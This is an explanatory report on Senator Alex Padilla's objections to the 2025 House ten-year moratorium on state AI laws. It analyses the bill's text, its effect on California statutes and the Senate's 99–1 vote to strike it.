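# Alex Padilla's opposition to the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI regulation

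## What the moratorium would have done to California's AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a moratorium, a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Alex Padilla, a Democratic US senator for California, objected to the moratorium in a statement in June, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. California had a large stake in the outcome because it had passed more AI bills than any other state and was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to the California Legislature's *Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter of protest to the House from a bipartisan group of state lawmakers.

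Padilla had made state law himself. According to Senator Alex Padilla's *About Alex*, his official biography, he won election to the California State Senate in 2006, served two terms there, and in 2014 won election as secretary of state, the official who oversees California's elections. He entered the US Senate in January 2021 by appointment to the seat Kamala Harris left when she became vice president, and won election to it in November 2022. He sits on the Senate Budget Committee. (Steve Padilla, a California state senator, is a different person.)

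### The legal tool and the budget bill

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Preemption can be implied, when a state law conflicts with a federal one, or express, when Congress writes the prohibition into a statute. The moratorium was express preemption, as *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) explained. Both men supported the idea, and their question-and-answer guide shows how its supporters understood it.

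The moratorium's sponsors put it in a budget reconciliation bill. The Senate limits debate on these bills, which deal with spending, taxes and the debt limit, and can pass them by simple majority. Most other bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so a stand-alone ban on state AI laws would have needed Democratic support.

Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which keeps out "extraneous" matter. A senator can object that a provision has no effect on the budget, or that its budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. If the presiding officer agrees, on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it. Opponents thought the moratorium clearly violated the rule, since its main effect was to limit the states. Supporters pointed to the $500 million for federal AI systems in the same section of the bill.

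### The House text, clause by clause

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, introduced the measure to end what he called a patchwork of state rules. The committee released the text on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press' *Tracker Detail* (2025), and approved it 30 to 24 along party lines on 14 May. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried unsuccessfully to strike the ban in the House Rules Committee. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on 22 May.

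The bill passed by the U.S. House of Representatives would have barred any state "or political subdivision thereof" from enforcing, for ten years from enactment, any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce".

A "political subdivision" is a city, a county or any other local body, so the ban would have covered San Francisco's ordinance against rent-setting algorithms as well as state laws.

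The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws. Legislatures could still have passed such laws, although news reports often described the measure as a ban on enacting them too. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded that states would be unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. The measure applied regardless of when a law was passed, so it would have treated a 2018 statute and a 2030 statute alike. Its effect on private lawsuits is less clear. The text binds governments, but does not settle whether a state court enforces state law when it hears a citizen's claim. Cantwell assumed that it does, and counted laws that let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue among those that would be blocked.

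The bill's definitions were broad. An AI system was any data system, hardware, tool or utility that ran even partly on AI. The term "automated decision system" covered any process, with or without AI, that was derived from statistical modelling or data analytics and materially influenced a human decision by producing a score, classification or recommendation. An ordinary credit score would seem to qualify. The bill took its definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute, and the California legislators complained that it was broad enough to cover spell-checkers, spam filters and robot vacuum cleaners.

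The words about interstate commerce, a late addition, narrowed the ban slightly, but their effect on a state's own use of AI was uncertain. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a law-by-law study for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) thought California's SB 896 would probably survive because it governs state agencies' use of generative AI. Cantwell, however, thought a state could still regulate AI that it built, but not its own purchase and use of commercial AI products.

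### The exemptions

A state law could escape the ban if it met all of these conditions:

- Its primary purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or help its deployment, or to streamline procedures such as licensing, zoning and procurement so that people adopt AI more easily.
- It places no substantive requirement on AI (the bill lists design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and taxation, among others) unless federal law imposes that requirement, or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions.
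- It charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, reflects costs and treats comparable systems alike.

States could also have enforced any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. House Republicans added this exemption between the committee vote and the floor vote. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the change followed talks with consumer protection groups and dealt with enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material.

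The word "and" joins the three bulleted conditions, so on a strict reading a law must meet all three to be exempt. A general consumer protection law treats AI like any other product, but its primary purpose is not to spread AI, so the exemption would not cover it. Frazier and Thierer listed the conditions as if each were a separate exception. Haykel, who was critical of the ban, also treated the protection for general laws as standing alone. The text does not support these readings. Few AI laws charge a fee, so if the absence of a fee were enough to exempt a law, the moratorium would have blocked almost nothing.

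General laws had a better defence in the operative sentence, because a fraud statute that never mentions AI arguably does not "regulate" AI systems and so needs no exemption. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who backed the ban, assured colleagues in a House hearing that states would be free to apply consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. But the bill did not define "regulating". Frazier and Thierer expected courts to resolve some doubts in the states' favour, under a presumption that Congress does not lightly displace state law, but they conceded that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express bans.

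### How much of California's law was at risk

According to a CalMatters story that The Markup (2025) carried on 16 May, the moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing more than 20 laws signed in 2024 and put 30 bills in the legislature at risk. One of those bills would have required insurers to report when they use AI to deny health care. Another would have required developers to evaluate their systems before anyone used them to decide on jobs, health care or housing. KQED also ran the story, as *Californians Would Lose AI Protections Under Bill Advancing in Congress*.

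The figure of 20 is a rough count. Some of the 2024 laws had not taken effect by May 2025. The story also appeared before the House added the criminal-penalty exemption, which would presumably have spared California's new ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. SB 896 might have survived as well. But the count also leaves out older privacy rights, and it could not include anything California enacted later.

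That last category has grown quickly. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents (Axios, *Newsom signs major California AI bill*, 2025). WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) summarises another batch he signed a year later, including SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers, and SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots. All of these laws fall within the decade the moratorium would have covered, and none seems mainly intended to speed the adoption of AI.

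### One law put to the test

The California AI Transparency Act, or SB 942, is a good test case for the House text because it is plainly about AI. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, wrote it, and Newsom signed it in September 2024. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act (2024)*, applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users and are open to the public in California. These companies must offer a free tool that lets anyone check whether their system made or altered an image, video or audio clip. Where technically feasible and reasonable, they must also embed a hidden mark in such content with the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must give users the option of adding a visible label as well. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty,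 and each day counts as a separate violation.

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels enforce the Act. The attorney general acts for the state and the others act for its political subdivisions, so the moratorium would have applied to every public enforcer. A generative AI system is an AI system under the federal definition, and one with a million users a month is almost certainly in interstate commerce. Duties to mark content and build a detection tool are regulation in any ordinary sense of the word. The moratorium would therefore have covered the Act unless an exemption applied.

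The Act exists to let people trace where content came from. It removes no legal obstacle to AI and streamlines no procedure, so on the strict reading it does not qualify for an exemption. It would also fail if the condition on substantive requirements were the only one, because it imposes duties of design and data handling, backed by civil liability, that have no source in federal law and that in 2024 applied only to generative AI. Someone who faked a photograph with conventional editing software did not have to add a hidden mark. The Act meets the condition on fees because it charges none, but that alone does not exempt it. The exemption for criminal penalties does not apply either, because the $5,000 penalty is civil.

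Cantwell also listed the Act among the laws the moratorium would preempt. California could have kept the Act but collected no penalties under it until 2035. Becker worried at the time about a delay of "a year or two or 10". The state itself moved the Act's start from January to August 2026, and it is now in effect. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed amendments that, according to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), strengthen the Act "to address evolving technology".

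### Where lawyers disagreed

Privacy law was much harder to classify. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 applies to businesses that handle personal data, whatever technology they use, and Frazier and Thierer expected it to remain enforceable. Cantwell also thought that state privacy laws would mostly survive. The dispute was over particular provisions, above all the right to opt out of profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person. Cantwell counted 17 states with such a right, including California, and believed the moratorium would cover it. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a letter to Senate leaders signed by privacy regulators and attorneys general, took the same position. It also warned that the moratorium would put in doubt the rules on automated decision-making that California's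 voters had instructed the agency to write.

Others were less sure. Haykel judged a similar Texas law only "possibly" void because a court might confine the ban to laws mainly about AI, though he thought this would conflict with the ban's plain meaning. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, told CalMatters that one could reasonably read the exemptions as protecting California's privacy law, but that it would be risky to count on judges agreeing. Those who expected the moratorium to void the opt-out right seem to have had the stronger case. The bill's definition of an automated decision system covers even scoring by plain statistics, so a right to refuse automated profiling almost necessarily regulates such systems. It is hard to think of a comparable system outside the definition that the law could treat the same way.

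The California legislators also argued that the moratorium was unconstitutional under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). In that case the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, on the ground that Congress may regulate private actors but may not order states not to legislate. The legislators said the moratorium had the same defect, since it barred states from regulating AI companies and set no federal rules to replace theirs. Frazier and Thierer replied that Congress had previously removed state rules and taxes without creating a new regime, in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The moratorium never became law, so no court ruled on the question.

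### No federal law behind it

The legislators were right about the missing federal rule. Apart from the ban, the section of the bill contained only definitions and the $500 million, which the Commerce Department was to spend largely on modernising its own computer systems. It placed no duty on any AI company, and there was no general AI statute elsewhere in federal law to take over. Members of Congress introduced more than 220 AI-related bills in 2024 and passed four, according to AI Index figures cited by CalMatters, while the states passed more than 130. An Associated Press story in Fortune (2025) noted one exception, a bipartisan bill against distributing real or AI-generated intimate images without consent. President Trump signed it that same month as the Take It Down Act, which covered only that harm.

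Supporters replied that the moratorium would pause only AI-specific state laws. Federal rules on discrimination, unfair trade practices and product safety would still have applied to AI, and Congress could have legislated at any time during the ten years. Both points are correct, but neither would have kept in force duties that exist only in state law. In June, Representative Matsui (2025) and fellow California members of the House gave the Senate the example of AB 3030, a state law that requires health providers to tell patients when AI has written certain messages to them. If that law had been suspended, a clinic in Sacramento could have stopped telling patients, and no general federal AI statute would have required it to resume.

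## Padilla's objections in June 2025 and the replies to them

Padilla's first known comment on the moratorium came on 3 June 2025, twelve days after the House passed its bill. He told the news site Axios that the ban "does not belong in a budget bill" and called it "ludicrous" that Republicans had decided to "jam in this provision" when they could have sought an agreement on AI with Democrats.

Padilla objected on procedural grounds that a budget bill was the wrong vehicle and that Republicans had acted alone. A senator who wanted Congress to override every state AI law through an ordinary bill with Democratic votes could have agreed with both objections. Padilla did not mention California's laws or say whether Congress should ever preempt state AI law.

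A week later, Padilla addressed the substance a little more directly. Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025) quotes him as calling AI regulation "an important conversation" for which the budget was "the wrong place". He also said, "I wouldn't want to go backward in California in this space", referring to his state's rules but not to any particular law.

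These two remarks appear to be his only public comments before the vote. His Senate website seems to have no release on the moratorium from May, June or July 2025, and he does not appear to have made a floor speech about it. Other Democrats were more outspoken. On 3 June, Jeff Merkley of Oregon attacked the "blanket, 10-year ban" on the Senate floor, in a speech printed as *AI Civil Rights Act* (Congressional Record, 2025). Ed Markey of Massachusetts spoke the same day and promised a formal challenge under Senate rules, according to *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025).

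### The other Senator Padilla

Steve Padilla, the California state senator, made two harsher remarks the same week. He told Axios he could not think of a more "irresponsible or stupid thing to do" than for Congress to pass the moratorium. Asked whether states should sue if it passed, he said "every option is on the table."

Readers could easily credit both lines to the wrong Padilla. Axios introduced the state senator as "California Sen. Steve Padilla", a title that would also fit a US senator from California, and then called him "Padilla". Steve Padilla's answer about lawsuits comes directly before Alex Padilla's statement. Axios' San Francisco version of the story, *California AI bills advance as Congress considers state-level regulation ban*, quotes only Steve, again mostly by surname. The summary in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), his best-known AI law, can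 also mislead because it is headed "SB 243, Padilla".

That bill gave Steve Padilla a direct stake in the federal fight. It covered companion chatbots, AI systems that imitate human social interaction, and the state Senate was due to vote on it the day Axios published. The version before the Senate would have barred operators from using a bot to boost engagement and required a clear label saying the bot was not human. Operators would also have had to report each year how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users. Another of his bills, SB 420, would have required that people be told when an automated system made decisions about them and, in some cases, let them appeal to a human reviewer.

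SB 243 passed the state Senate by 33 to 3 and the Assembly by 59 to 1, according to the Office of State Senator Steve Padilla. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and the list of new laws from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) identifies the bill's author by his full name. Operators must disclose that users are talking to a chatbot, maintain safeguards against harmful content such as material on suicide or self-harm, and report annually to the state. Some duties applied at once and others phase in by July 2027, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). Families can sue operators who break the law.

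The moratorium would probably have stopped state officials from enforcing all of this. In *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, listed chatbot disclosure rules among the laws the moratorium would "almost certainly" have blocked.

In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections* (Office of State Senator Steve Padilla), Steve Padilla attacked a ballot initiative that he said would make SB 243 very hard to strengthen. He said Silicon Valley had turned to the initiative after failing to get Congress to preempt state AI laws. He was also an author of SB 1119, the chatbot audit law that Newsom signed in 2026. His office's releases generally call him "Senator Padilla", so a search for the US senator's views on preemption can easily return Steve Padilla's.

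### Whether it belonged in a budget bill

In May, outside observers doubted that the House ban could survive the Byrd rule. Lawyers at Covington wrote in *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Inside Global Tech, 2025) that the Senate parliamentarian could find any budget effect "merely incidental" to the policy, because stopping a state from enforcing its own law does not directly change what the federal government spends or collects. With 53 seats, Republicans would then have needed seven Democrats to keep the provision. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, was also cautious, answering "we'll see" when reporters asked whether it would hold up, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025).

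Obernolte answered in the House Energy and Commerce Committee that the ban would "safeguard" the bill's $500 million for federal AI systems. Guthrie said it would "protect the integrity of this project", according to the IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) quoted Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, who reconstructed the argument more fully. On this reasoning, diverging state laws slow the spread of commercial AI, and the government then struggles to modernise with products it buys on that market. He expected critics to call the link contrived.

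In a letter of 5 June, reproduced in *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025), California's House Democrats pointed out that the Supremacy Clause already prevents states from regulating federal agencies. No state AI law could therefore stop the Commerce Department from buying what it wanted. This answers the claim that states might obstruct the project directly, but not the argument about the wider market. Still, any saving from the wider market would reach the Treasury only through the whole AI industry, which makes it a very incidental budget effect.

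The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled on a different text, in which Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had rewritten the ban as a condition on federal broadband grants. Cruz told Privacy Daily that his version had a better chance under the Byrd rule and added, "That's why we introduced it that way." A grant condition is a term of federal spending, which gives it a claim to be budgetary that a free-standing ban lacks.

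On 21 June MacDonough advised that Cruz's version complied with the Byrd rule. The provision would therefore not need 60 votes, as MLex reported in *Proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement survives US Senate's Byrd rule* (2025). The Covington lawyers called the ruling a surprise in *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (Inside Global Tech, 2025), and thought the House ban would likely have failed. According to Axios (2025), it helped that an official cost estimate now showed a small budget effect for parts of the section, and that Cruz had set aside $25 million for AI infrastructure contracts.

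MacDonough reopened the matter on 26 June by asking Cruz to clarify the text, and cleared it again the next day (The Hill, *Senate parliamentarian greenlights AI moratorium again*, 2025). Arnold and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought she had still not ruled on a further defect (*Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, 2025). They argued from the requirement that the moratorium be a "necessary term or condition" of federal spending. A state's promise not to enforce its AI laws could count as one. But the text also declared that participating states may not enforce such laws, and courts have read similar words in airline law as letting private companies sue. An AI company could then have used the moratorium to defeat a state's case in court. A right for companies that are not party to the grant is hard to describe as a term of the grant. Arnold and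 Bullock proposed to fix this by making the loss of the new broadband money the only penalty.

Padilla's words read more naturally as a view about where Congress ought to settle AI policy than as a claim that the provision would fail the Byrd rule. He did not mention the rule, and he spoke two days before Cruz released his text. The ruling on the Senate version would count against a claim about the rule, but it cannot determine where Congress ought to settle AI policy. The Democrats on the Budget Committee, where Padilla sits, made the same distinction in a note to *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans' "One Big, Beautiful Bill"* (Senate Budget Committee Democrats, 2025), which says that the parliamentarian's advice "is not a judgement on the relative merits of a particular policy". Cruz's explanation also supports Padilla's view, since it suggests that the sponsors chose the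 budget link to get the ban past the rule.

### Whether Republicans had shut Democrats out

The second objection is true of the bill itself. Republicans chose a procedure that needed no Democratic votes. In the House committee, they rejected an amendment to remove the ban, proposed by Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat. In the Senate, Commerce Committee Democrats asked for normal committee debate and amendment, according to *Blunt Rochester, Cantwell, Commerce Committee Democrats Call for Regular Order* (Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, 2025). Cantwell doubted that Republicans would want that process, because some of their own members opposed the ban.

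The sponsors also passed over a bipartisan starting point, the work of a House AI task force that included Obernolte and had examined the question in the previous Congress. According to the California Democrats' letter, the task force acknowledged the "risks" of a moratorium on state action and recommended a study of existing federal and state rules. The signatories opposed the ban and chose a passage that supported their position, but studying state laws is still a much milder step than suspending them for a decade.

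Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, served in the House just after ChatGPT appeared. He told Axios that narrow AI bills with strong support from both parties went nowhere, and that House majority leaders at one point let it be known that they would block all AI bills. Trahan (2025), in *Statement of Subcommittee Member Lori Trahan*, accused Republican leaders of killing a privacy bill, a transparency bill and protections for whistleblowers at technology companies. Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat, so both accounts come from Democrats.

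Congress had passed a bipartisan AI measure, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed two weeks before Padilla spoke. Republicans were not solely responsible for how little Congress had passed, since Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023 and 2024. Obernolte blamed the states, telling a House hearing that legislatures felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had helped to block a federal privacy law, according to the IAPP. He thought a moratorium would prevent the same thing from happening with AI.

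Padilla's complaint has some force because some Democrats were open to a deal. Trahan herself agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, as Privacy Daily reported in *House Republican AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims* (2025). Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's broad AI law, supported a pause of two to four years. It is impossible to know whether a shorter pause combined with federal rules could have won 60 votes.

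### The case for a single national rule

Padilla's two remarks did not address the supporters' main argument, the cost of following many different state laws. States considered 635 AI bills in 2024 and enacted nearly 100, and legislators proposed another 1,000 in the first half of 2025, according to the magazine Reason (2025). House Speaker Mike Johnson said it would be "a very dangerous thing" for all 50 states to have their own rules, as Law360 reported in *Commerce Official Turned US Rep. Slams 'Absurd' AI Proposal*. Most of the 2024 bills failed, and the count does not show how many of the rest would place incompatible requirements on a company.

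The argument is stronger for small firms because, unlike large companies, they often cannot afford lawyers in every state. Obernolte therefore presented the moratorium as a help to small companies, not to Big Tech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, also argued that conflicting laws hurt small businesses most. Jackson, who opposed the moratorium, said he was sympathetic to this point.

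Some of the evidence did little to show the cost of having 50 sets of state rules. Thierer told a House hearing that European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on complying with regulations, and that two-thirds do not understand their duties under the EU AI Act. Those figures suggest that heavy regulation is expensive, which is a reason to want light rules, but the Act is a single law for the whole European Union.

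Competition with China was the other main theme. "We have to beat China," Guthrie said on 24 June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). He thought the country had talent and capital but still needed energy and "the right regulatory structure". Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in ITIF's *Loss of AI Moratorium Means No Guardrails Against Costly State AI Laws* (2025) that China was pursuing a coordinated national strategy while American companies faced conflicting state rules. Neither man estimated how much state laws had slowed American developers. Cruz cited as a precedent Congress's 1998 freeze on internet taxes, which he credited with part of the technology boom. But by his own account, productivity had been setting records for five years by 2000, so the boom had started before the freeze.

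### The answers from California

Other Californians, not Padilla, replied to these points. The House Democrats denied that safeguards and leadership in AI were at odds. They argued that sensible rules make people more willing to use AI, and that California had become home to most of the leading companies while also leading on regulation. But those companies had grown before most of the state's AI laws took effect, so their success cannot show that the laws are harmless.

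The California Privacy Protection Agency and its co-signers called the worry about a patchwork of state laws "overstated" and pointed out that states copy one another. California passed the first law on notifying people of data breaches in 2002, and every state now has a similar one. Nearly 20 states followed its 2018 privacy law with broad privacy laws of their own, which the regulators described as "remarkably consistent". They added that federal health and financial privacy laws let states set stricter standards. The breach and privacy laws are good evidence that state rules can converge without Congress, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because AI bills cover subjects as different as chatbots, hiring and election ads, and Colorado's legislators were already trying to roll back their own AI law.

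Much of the disagreement was about whether Congress would regulate AI once it had stopped the states from doing so. Guthrie insisted that "We're not going to substitute something with nothing" and said the pause need last only until his committee had written a national standard. Obernolte told the same committee in May that no one wanted the pause to last ten years. But the House text did not tie the pause's length to the passage of any federal law. Thierer's original 2024 proposal for a "learning period" gives further reason to doubt that Congress would act, since he wanted it to limit burdensome new federal mandates as well as state ones, as Hendrix recounted.

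Jackson thought the promise of a national standard was not credible. He told Axios that the choice was between a patchwork from 50 states and "the overwhelming likelihood of nothing".

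## How the Senate struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1

Padilla had first criticised the House version of the moratorium, but the Senate never voted on that version. Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium several times in June, first to make it comply with the Byrd rule and later to win over Republicans who disliked it.

### From a ban to a grant condition

Cruz released his first text on 5 June. It offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI regulations for ten years. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law and gave it more than $42 billion to extend high-speed internet.

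A committee aide said the condition would also cover any of the original BEAD money that the government had not yet obligated, or legally committed to a recipient, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Budget Bill Attempts to Tie BEAD Funds to AI Regulation* (2025) reported that the bill also let the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, "deobligate" grants, or take them back, from states that did not comply with the moratorium. Those states could therefore lose original BEAD money even though NTIA had announced in December 2024 that it had obligated all of it.

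Roll Call at first described the moratorium as dropped. Alvarez (2025) disagreed in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. She called Cruz's first text "functionally standalone" because it would have bound states whether or not they accepted the new money. The text also left out the House exemption for criminal laws.

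### Whether the $42 billion was at risk

By 23 June the provision had been renamed a "temporary pause", according to Axios (2025). Cruz published a revised text two days later. His office said that only states that chose to take a share of the $500 million would have to pause their laws, and that the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this. Maria Cantwell replied that the bill still held "$42 billion in BEAD funding hostage", as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported.

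The bill's wording supported Cantwell, according to *The Senate’s AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), a clause-by-clause analysis by the Center for American Progress. The bill withheld "amounts made available to carry out this section" from states that did not comply, and "this section" was the part of the US Code that governs all BEAD money, old and new. Every state would have had to certify its compliance in its regular BEAD reports, even if it had turned down the new money. NTIA also still held most of the original funds because it had to approve each state's final plan before releasing them, so it could have delayed approval until a state agreed to the pause.

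Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NTIA, made the suspicion worse by posting that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI" and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". A voluntary program could do that only if every state joined.

Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that Cruz's 27 June rewrite, which the parliamentarian cleared, specified that the condition did not cover all $42 billion. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the new text addressed nearly all of its concerns about the older money.

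NTIA could still take back a state's BEAD grant if the state took any of the new $500 million fund and then enforced its AI laws. An even split of the fund among the 56 states and territories would have given each less than $9 million, compared with roughly $760 million each from the original BEAD program. A state that valued its AI laws had little reason to accept the new money. If the choice was really voluntary, California could have declined it and enforced all its laws.

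By 30 June the argument was about whether states could refuse the $500 million. Cantwell's office said Lutnick could add the money to states' existing allocations and reject any broadband plan that left it out. Cruz's office insisted that taking it was voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025). Cantwell's fear had some basis in the final text (Congressional Record, 2025), which gave the money to the BEAD program as a whole. The text did not create a separate application for the new fund or give states an explicit right to refuse it.

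### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had voiced concerns about the moratorium since May. She wanted to protect child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on Amendment 2602, which would cut the moratorium from ten years to five. According to Cruz, President Trump called it "a terrific agreement".

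The amendment let states keep enforcing "generally applicable" laws and gave examples, including laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It also avoided a flaw in the House exemptions, which required a law that put no special requirements on AI to also have promoting AI as its primary purpose. Under the amendment, a law had to meet only one of these two conditions, along with the condition on fees.

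But the exemption protected general laws only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". The Institute for Law & AI thought this condition would defeat Blackburn's purpose. The ELVIS Act almost exclusively targets AI, so nearly all its burden falls on AI companies. The institute also pointed to a comma before the words "that may address", which suggested that the burden test applied to every kind of law listed, not just the last, common law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill* reproduced this analysis alongside objections from the American Civil Liberties Union, trade unions and Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally.

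Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, told Reason that the longer exemption made Blackburn's laws more likely to survive. It probably did, compared with the earlier text, but a law written for AI is still hard to call "generally applicable", whatever its subject. For example, the deal would have done little to protect California's AI Transparency Act, because the act's duties apply only to generative AI.

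### Why Blackburn withdrew

Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of Monday 30 June. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed "federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act" and a framework for online privacy.

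She had come under pressure from her own side. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Senate Scraps Controversial AI Moratorium In Overnight Voting Session* described an outcry from child safety advocates, Republican governors and many House Republicans. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had led a letter against the moratorium from 17 Republican governors, more than half of the party's total. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that a moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

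On the Senate floor, Cruz instead blamed "outside interests" and said those who hated the moratorium included China, Gavin Newsom and the head of a teachers' union. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, pointed out that he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had opposed it. A Republican from Tennessee is much more likely to have listened to these state officials than to Newsom.

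Democrats had already filed an amendment when Blackburn changed sides. Ed Markey had announced on 10 June that he would file one, and he and Cantwell did so on 30 June. Cantwell and Blackburn had also held an online discussion of the moratorium with the attorneys general of their states on 18 June, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

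After the deal collapsed, Blackburn and Cantwell offered a new amendment, number 2814, with Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, names all four, while the Congressional Record lists only Blackburn and Cantwell as proposing it. The amendment's operative text, "Strike section 40012," removed both the moratorium and the $500 million.

### The roll call

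Cruz spoke at 4:04 a.m. on 1 July, well into the vote-a-rama, the long series of amendment votes before the Senate's final vote on a reconciliation bill. He withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." Blackburn asked for a recorded vote anyway. The vote lasted from 4:09 to 4:24, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

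In record vote 363, 99 senators voted to strike the moratorium and one voted against. Padilla voted yes, as did his fellow California senator Adam Schiff and Cruz himself. (The Congressional Record prints the vote under 30 June because the session ran overnight.) Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He had recently announced his retirement, which he said gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes", and he opposed the wider budget bill. He does not seem to have explained this vote.

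The Senate passed the whole bill at 12:02 p.m. that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Collins, Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky were the only Republicans to vote against it. Padilla also voted no, even though the moratorium had been removed. During the vote-a-rama he had offered a motion to send the bill back to the Finance Committee, which failed 47 to 53, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery's *Monday, June 30th, 2025* (2025). The AI section came under the Commerce Committee instead. The House accepted the Senate's version, without the moratorium, by 218 to 214 on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day.

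### Landslide or lost cause

Senator Edward Markey said the vote "sent a clear message" that Congress would not sacrifice children and local communities to enrich "Big Tech billionaires", in his office's *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025). Alvarez, however, thought the moratorium failed because of how Cruz had drafted it to fit the reconciliation rules, and "not because almost all U.S. senators oppose a ban on state AI laws". Her caution is more persuasive because she opposed the moratorium and could have presented the result as a rejection of preemption.

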